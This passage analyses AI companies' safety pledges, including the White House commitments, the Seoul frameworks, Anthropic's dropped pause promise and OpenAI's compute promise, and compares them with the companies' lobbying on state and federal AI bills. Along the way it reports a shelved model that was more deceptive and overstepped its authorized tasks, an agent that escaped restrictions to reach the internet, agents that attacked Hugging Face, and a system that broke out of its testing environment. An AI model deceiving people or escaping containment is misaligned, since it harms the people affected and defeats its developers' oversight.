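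Scores based on public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Many companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls to just under 50%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

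The scores also can't show what the promises changed, because there is no comparison group. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, their high scores are partly due to the kind of companies that signed first, as was the case with the early joiners of the 33/50 program.

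### The Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each company would explain what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so for a model, it would not develop or release it.

The promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline, so anyone could check whether companies kept it. About 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by late 2025. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models. The company promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

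*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed assessment of the frameworks, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or named a capability level at which they would pause development.

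These scores are lower than the White House scores mainly because the standard is much higher. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any reasonable step toward a vague promise, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with what a well-run nuclear or aviation company might do. A developer could keep its Seoul promise and still score 20%. Stelling and colleagues also assessed only what companies wrote down, and a company with a weak document may be careful in practice. But the lack of pausing thresholds is a serious gap even by the companies' own standard, because holding back a model was the part of the Seoul promise that could cost them the most.

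### Three disputed promises

#### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on this work over four years. Ten months later both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike as writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

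Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that there was "no proven playbook" for developing such powerful AI and that practical experience would help guide them, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Their statement did not mention the 20%. After several senators asked about it that summer, OpenAI said the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just on one team. Altman described it as at least 20% of the company's computing resources.

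That explanation may be sincere, but it changes the size of the promise as well as its recipient. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, used 100 units in the next year, and tripled its use every year after that. It would use 4,000 units over the four years. Twenty percent of what it had secured by July 2023 would be 20 units, or 0.5% of that total, while 20% of everything it used would be 800 units, 40 times as much.

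Altman's version is therefore far more generous if OpenAI defines "safety efforts" narrowly, but the term could include work that any company selling a chatbot has to do, such as filtering out abusive requests. The four years end in July 2027. To show that it has kept the promise, OpenAI would have to publish how much computing power it used in total, how much went to safety, and what it counted as safety.

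#### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the White House commitments, AI companies promised to publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days, but had not yet published a report. It published a six-page document about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April.

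Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety beforehand, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected that a model anyone can use is already public, whatever the company calls it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

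A report is most useful before millions of people start using the model. A delay of a few weeks is still a small failure if the tests were good, and companies do learn from trial releases. But Google's reading of the promise would let any company postpone its report for as long as it called a model experimental. California's SB 53 has since closed much of this gap by requiring large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it.

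#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit asked other companies for something similar. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of the strictest measures are now among the recommendations.

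Anthropic said it made the change because its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, governments had done less than it had hoped, and no company could achieve the strongest security measures alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors continued would help nobody, and he denied that the change was a U-turn. The company also made new promises, including regular public reports on the risks of its models.

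Like OpenAI with its profit cap, Anthropic dropped an expensive promise as the time to keep it approached. But Kaplan's point about competitors gives Anthropic a stronger defense than OpenAI had, and Anthropic announced the change instead of quietly reinterpreting the old wording. Legislators are better off knowing that a company will not pause on its own than relying on a promise it no longer expects to keep. Still, anyone who opposed a law in 2023 because Anthropic had already promised to pause could no longer make that argument once Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026.

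### A shelved model and a paused training run

These disputes are mostly about wording, so they are weak evidence of what companies do when safety costs them money. OpenAI faced this situation in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

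The decision left OpenAI without a new flagship for a few weeks, until it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The gap fell during a period when OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow. The missing model may have contributed to the lack of growth, but competition or weak demand could also explain it.

OpenAI had also paused its training. On September 20, one of its AI agents reached the live internet through a gap in restrictions that OpenAI believed had cut it off. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had checked the repair (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). This was OpenAI's second pause. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses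 training a second time* (2026) reported that the security improvements OpenAI had made after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July had not been enough.

Idle computers and a missed launch cost OpenAI money, so they are better evidence than another statement of principle. But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decisions. After the Hugging Face attack, another escape could have brought more lawsuits and stricter laws, and customers have little use for a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The shelved model shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but not whether OpenAI would also hold back a profitable model that was safe for its customers and dangerous to everyone else.

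### Letting outside evaluators in

Outsiders usually learn about such decisions from the company itself. In September, Dario Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to change this at Anthropic by giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Unlike the other steps he proposed, this one did not depend on what competitors did.

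Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work in October. OpenAI described its own arrangements with four organizations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The terms differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with less access for other organizations | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
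| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Right to publish | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but other evaluators have more limited rights | Each organization publishes independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

A company's right to delay an evaluator's report could matter as much as its right to redact it. If an evaluator finishes a critical report a week before a model's launch and agrees to wait a month, customers and legislators won't read it until after the launch. A short delay can be justified, for example to give the company time to fix a security hole before attackers learn about it. Readers can check whether a report states how long the company delayed it and marks where the company removed text.

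Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, whereas the companies chose these evaluators and invited them in. METR probably has less reason to be lenient than TRUSTe had, because its reputation depends on being willing to embarrass developers, and it had already published a critical investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face attack. Still, the arrangement will be most convincing if an evaluator publishes something damaging and the company lets it keep its access.

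OpenAI followed Anthropic quickly, which supports one of Amodei's main arguments for trusting his company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one developer adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in it. If he is right, a company that breaks a safety promise can lose recruits even when no court will penalize it.

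Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. He also thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, so a race to copy them might not make AI safe enough. OpenAI also had other reasons to let evaluators in that autumn, because it had suffered the Hugging Face attack and California was investigating it.

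### Four leaders call for a slower pace

In his September essay, Amodei proposed evaluators and also argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted democratic governments and companies to agree on common standards and limits to the speed of progress, and then to seek agreement with countries such as China.

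Dario Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12, and the leaders of three rival developers supported him the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released that day, Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

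In July, 1,171 people at frontier developers, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The timing suggests a political motive as well. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, some members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

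Other critics pointed to commercial motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could help preserve its lead. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions of dollars on ever larger models might not be the best sales pitch. A company that already wanted to spend less on training would give up little by agreeing to slow down.

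#### David Sacks's dare

That night David Sacks, an investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules written in its own favor.

This is a reasonable test, because a company that waits for a law gives up nothing while it waits. But the companies can reasonably answer that if Anthropic alone stopped for a year, its customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and the field might advance almost as fast, led by a less careful company. Sacks had himself spent the day drawing attention to the argument that slowing down helps foreign adversaries catch up. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that American companies could not safely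 slow down by more than their lead over China.

The companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. So Sacks was asking each company to slow down on its own, even though it makes most sense for them to do so together.

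That answer explains why a company would refuse a long pause, but not why it would refuse a short one. A developer with a lead of several months can use some of that time for safety work and still be ahead. It also needs no one's permission to let evaluators in, hold back a bad model or move staff to safety research. A fair version of the dare would be to ask a company how much of its lead it had given up.

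### What has happened since

On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on what he calls "Super Intelligence". They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says the accord encourages companies across the industry to take steps similar to the embedded evaluators. But it created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

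The accord might replace a law or become one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. If it does, the companies will have written the first draft of the rules, as they did with Europe's code on disinformation. If it doesn't, the accord will have the same main weakness as the 2023 commitments, which included no way to check whether companies kept them.

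Anthropic had called for a slower pace, but in early November an independent monitoring group found that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Work already in progress can't stop overnight, and the finding came less than two months after Amodei's essay.

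On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to projects such as alignment.

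The delay goes further than Anthropic's revised policy seems to require, since the company acted alone and its rivals had promised nothing in return. It is also early evidence about the effect of the stock market listing. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so its new investors will bear part of the cost. A skeptic could reply that these investors had already bought their shares, and that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic currently sells.

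Six weeks is also short compared with the time saved by faster development. If a generation of models took 52 weeks to develop at last year's pace, it would take 26 weeks at twice that pace. A six-week delay makes that 32 weeks, so Anthropic would still be developing models about 1.6 times as fast as last year.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Researchers could keep using older models during the wait, and Anthropic will presumably decide which models advance the frontier.

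Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards for more powerful models, and limits that would change over time on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These are proposals for the industry, like OpenAI's wealth fund. The pause OpenAI had carried out in September was a response to a security failure.

Anthropic has so far responded to Sacks's dare with one short delay. Outsiders will soon learn whether training starts in January, but a shortage of chips or a technical problem could also cause a delay. METR's six staff can find out whether Anthropic spent the extra weeks on security and alignment, and their agreement with the company lets them publish the answer. Nobody had that access in 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research.

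## What the companies do in legislatures while they promise

On October 16, 2026, two days before Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to the public, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The conduct test depends on such documents because they show what a company asks legislators for when it doesn't expect the public to see the request.

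The test compares a company's promises with its positions on named bills, its lobbying and its political spending. The bills have to be named because general support for regulation doesn't commit a company to any particular rule. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models, and Microsoft published a similar proposal that month. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft wanted the Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. People do change their minds, but anyone who relied only on the 2023 statements would have misjudged both companies.

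The timing of a company's support also matters. Endorsing a bill before the vote can help it pass and can anger the company's allies, while praising it after the governor has signed it carries no such risk.

### Five companies on state laws

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which makes developers publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Between Newsom's veto and his signing of SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

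| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Ten-year freeze (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for exemptions, then welcomed the signed law | Welcomed the signed law | Had asked for federal relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed before the vote | Criticized an early version, then welcomed the signed law | Opposed |
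| Google | Opposed | No endorsement | No endorsement | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Praised the signed law | No endorsement | Lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | No endorsement | No endorsement | No endorsement | Lobbied for it |

OpenAI came closest to asking openly for a promise to replace a law. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government shield AI companies from state laws as part of a voluntary partnership. That August it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's voluntary code for AI models or a testing agreement with a federal agency. It is reasonable to argue that a second set of tests may add paperwork without adding safety. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement, and California would then have had nothing to enforce. The final law lets developers follow a federal standard instead only for incident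 reports, and only where that standard is at least as strict.

The praise that followed SB 53 required little of the companies, but it had consequences. As the White House prepared to attack state AI laws that November, Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote a letter defending them. It cited Anthropic's endorsement and quoted OpenAI as "pleased" that the state had created a path toward harmonization with federal rules. Companies that had praised the law would have found it harder to call it unworkable.

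Anthropic has the strongest record of support in the table, although its support was conditional. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Dario Amodei later described working on a substitute for SB 1047, talking to governors and supporting tighter laws in several states. A legislator who wanted the original SB 1047 could count Anthropic's requests for changes as opposition. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the company's disagreement with its rivals over a newer Massachusetts bill, which would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

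The White House saw a selfish motive in such support. In a leaked draft of its executive order, quoted in *Here's the Draft Trump Executive Order on AI*, it blamed laws like California's on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". SB 53 places little new burden on Anthropic, because the company already published a safety framework. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published one, so the law gave Anthropic hardly any advantage over its largest rivals.

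### Trade groups and executives

The industry does much of its lobbying through trade groups rather than in individual companies' names. In March 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing. The legislature passed the bill, and the governor signed it despite CCIA's request in May for a veto (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

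CCIA also makes a promise, estimating that federal preemption would improve the national budget by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that (94%) is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and no company has offered to cover any shortfall in revenue.

The nonprofit arm of another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 to meet executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Shaw (2026) notes in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that, four days after the aides returned, two House members released a draft bill to block state AI laws. The draft was 269 pages long, so its sponsors must have written nearly all of it before the trip, which makes the visit better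 evidence of access to aides than of influence over the text.

A member company may disagree with its trade group, so treating every CCIA letter as the view of Google or Meta would be unfair. But companies pay for these groups and can dissent in public, as Anthropic has done on state laws. A reader can ask a company whether it agrees with its group on a particular bill, and a refusal to answer is modest evidence that it agrees.

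Executives' political donations should also be recorded separately from their companies' positions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million of their own money in 2025 to a political committee that wants to limit state AI laws. That committee then campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. OpenAI itself welcomed the act. A legislator considering a similar bill would probably pay more attention to the donation and the committee's campaign than to OpenAI's position.

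### Political money

Three groups of committees had announced large sums by early 2026, well before the November elections:

| Committee | Main funders | Sum by early 2026 | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and other investors | $125 million raised in 2025 | A single national policy in place of differing state laws |
| Meta's state committees | Meta | About $65 million planned | Electing state politicians who favor the AI industry |
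| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic | Electing candidates who favor AI safeguards |

The committees that wanted fewer state rules had over nine times what Anthropic gave to the other side. Anthropic's donation fits its public position better than Brockman's fits OpenAI's, but it still bought influence. A company that helps elect the people who will write its rules can expect access to them, even if it wants those rules to be strict.

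The political sums are also small compared with the benefit-sharing pledges. Anthropic's $20 million was about 0.03% of the value of its Public Benefit Fund at the IPO price. But a few million dollars can decide a primary election, and the winner may vote on a law worth billions to the donor.

### From a freeze to a floor

Companies can support a national AI law mainly because it would override state laws. The details of its preemption clause therefore matter as much as its safety rules.

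The first attempt to freeze state AI laws offered almost no safety rules in return. By June 2025, the House had passed the ten-year freeze in a budget bill. Amodei argued in The New York Times that Congress should instead write transparency rules for AI companies, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

President Trump tried again to block state AI laws, this time without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, but the resulting lawsuits can force a state to spend money defending its law.

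In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though not their use. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year. Breaking the safety rules could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

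Safety groups objected to the draft's preemption of state law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

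The sponsors narrowed the trade in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would block new state rules only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also let the government order a developer to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that ignored such an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Ignoring it for 30 days could cost $300 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Someone who cares about safety might therefore accept federal preemption if Congress passed a law this strong.

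On November 19 Trahan announced a further change, making the federal rules a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires two audits a year and Massachusetts requires three. Under a ceiling, Massachusetts couldn't enforce its third audit, but under a floor, companies would have to do all three. According to Trahan's new summary, state laws that protect people more than the bill does would survive, although she hadn't released the full text by the end of November. In less than 17 months, the industry had gone from a possible ten-year freeze to a bill that would leave it with both federal and state rules.

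In September, negotiators on the Senate's own bill were considering a legal duty for developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, let the company challenge that decision in court, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stopped by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican negotiator, said the two parties had not agreed on a bill.

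Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that three senators had come close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. This is the most direct sign that one developer can delay a federal law. Anthropic's motive is unclear, since it could have been holding out for stronger safeguards or weaker ones.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published, would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that California's AI laws use similar thresholds.

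Critics objected more to the procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can issue an order and then has to justify it if the company asks for a hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first. The public would be exposed to the model until the court ruled, but if the government turned out to be wrong, the company and its customers would avoid a needless shutdown.

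The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

Both bills would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. TRUSTe had the same incentive with its privacy seals. Anthropic's draft would, however, prohibit developers from tying an evaluator's pay to the result and require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim also prefers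 the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment to those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic had said it opposed preempting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Its draft would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The draft arguably meets the company's condition, because it would require outside evaluators and SB 53 doesn't. But it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so in that respect the public would have less protection than it has now.

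Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He described the draft as a translation of the company's published ideas, which it had shared with a small number of congressional offices. In December Amodei said some of those offices had asked for the text. He said he had not read it and that his staff had gone further than he intended, with preemption language that was too broad.

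That explanation is plausible, since chief executives don't read everything their lobbyists write. It also means a company's lobbying can depart from its chief executive's public statements without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unimpressed by Cimino's response. He argued that a bill offered to legislators is a starting point for bargaining, so a weak draft shows what compromise the company would accept.

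### Pledges and bills on one calendar

The calendar below lists the main pledges and proposals from the companies beside what legislatures and governments were doing at the time.

| Date | What the companies offered | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Safety commitments to the White House | Congress had no frontier AI bill close to passing |
| May–September 2024 | Safety frameworks promised in Seoul | California's legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it |
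| July–September 2025 | OpenAI suggested voluntary agreements as a substitute for state rules | The Senate rejected the ten-year freeze, and California enacted SB 53 |
| October–December 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment | Trump signed his order against state laws, and New York enacted a weakened RAISE Act |
| March–May 2026 | The foundation's $1 billion program and OpenAI's wealth fund proposal | Connecticut enacted SB 5 despite CCIA's objections |
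| June–July 2026 | OpenAI's reported offer of up to 5% of its shares | Sanders proposed his wealth fund, and the House sponsors released their draft and then the FRONTIER Act |
| September 2026 | Calls for a slower pace, and six companies' accord with Trump | Senate talks stalled, and members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence |
| October–November 2026 | Anthropic's 5%, outside evaluators and a training delay | Trahan turned the FRONTIER Act's ceiling into a floor |

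California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut all passed AI laws after 2023, which suggests that pledges don't reliably stop legislation. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. At that rate, a pledge could lower the average bill's chances by at most 12 percentage points. But a frontier AI bill that has already passed one chamber has a much better chance than average, so a pledge could reduce its chances by far more.

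The veto of SB 1047 is the industry's clearest victory over a state safety bill, and it came four months after the Seoul promises. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He didn't rely on the promises. Opposition from companies, investors and members of Congress probably mattered more than any pledge.

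No legislator seems to have abandoned an AI bill and publicly cited a company's promise as the reason. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act mostly cited the dangers of AI. Erin Houchin, a Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Incidents like this could cancel any goodwill a pledge has earned.

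The executive branch has been more willing to accept voluntary steps. In June Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and in September he signed the accord with six companies. Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled before dawn on the day the companies signed, so the accord is unlikely to have caused the stalemate. But it could make the talks harder to restart if senators decide the president has dealt with the problem.

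Political preemption could also have made laws milder instead of stopping them. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the June draft all require developers to publish safety frameworks, as companies had promised to do in Seoul. The public gains when a promise becomes a legal duty, but the law then starts from what the companies were already willing to do. When Hochul brought New York's bill closer to California's, its maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. The companies' pledges didn't directly cause that cut, but they were the model for the milder law that New York copied.

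It is too early to judge the benefit-sharing pledges by their effect on votes, because Congress has not voted on Sanders's wealth fund. The superintelligence ban, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar, is also far from becoming law. It would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and pause the development of advanced systems. It might help the FRONTIER Act by making it look moderate, and companies that fear a ban have more reason to accept audits. In November Casar said he would prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

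### Three explanations

A company that promises safety and lobbies on AI bills may want no law, a law on its own terms, or a law that would make everyone safer even at its own expense, and it could issue the same press release in each case.

Meta's record fits the first explanation best. It opposed SB 1047, lobbied for the ten-year freeze, set aside tens of millions of dollars for state elections, and spoke favorably of SB 53 only after it had passed. Google has a similar lobbying record but no comparable election committees of its own. Neither record proves that the company made its safety pledges to head off regulation. A company can believe that testing its models is right and still oppose a bill it thinks is badly written.

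OpenAI's requests to California look more like an attempt to shape the law, since the company accepted some duties and tried to choose who would check them. Anthropic's record is the hardest to classify. It opposed the freeze when most of the industry wanted it and backed SB 53 before the vote, which suggests that it sincerely wants a law, but its leaked draft suggests that it also wants protection from the government that would enforce one. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's focus on defending itself after the Trump administration singled it out. A company in that position could sincerely want regulation and still write a weak bill.

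Some company decisions, unlike more press releases, will help distinguish sincere promises from attempts to head off regulation. One is how a company responds to a law that would burden it more than its rivals. Supporting a rule that would delay its own next model, while rivals with less advanced models carried on, would be good evidence of sincerity.

Trahan's change to the FRONTIER Act gives legislators another chance to test companies' motives. The bill would still set national safety rules, but stricter state laws would now survive, so a company that wanted the bill mainly to escape state laws has little reason to support it. The technology industry group TechNet called the House sponsors' earlier proposal, which included the three-year freeze on state laws, "a constructive starting point." Once Trahan releases the full text, legislators can ask TechNet, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft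 whether they support the revised version.

Legislators can question Amodei in person, since he has said he will join Anthropic's lobbying in Washington and the states in the coming months. The company still has to give them a revised draft, and the preemption clause in that draft will show whether Anthropic accepts stricter state laws or only regretted the wording of the first version.
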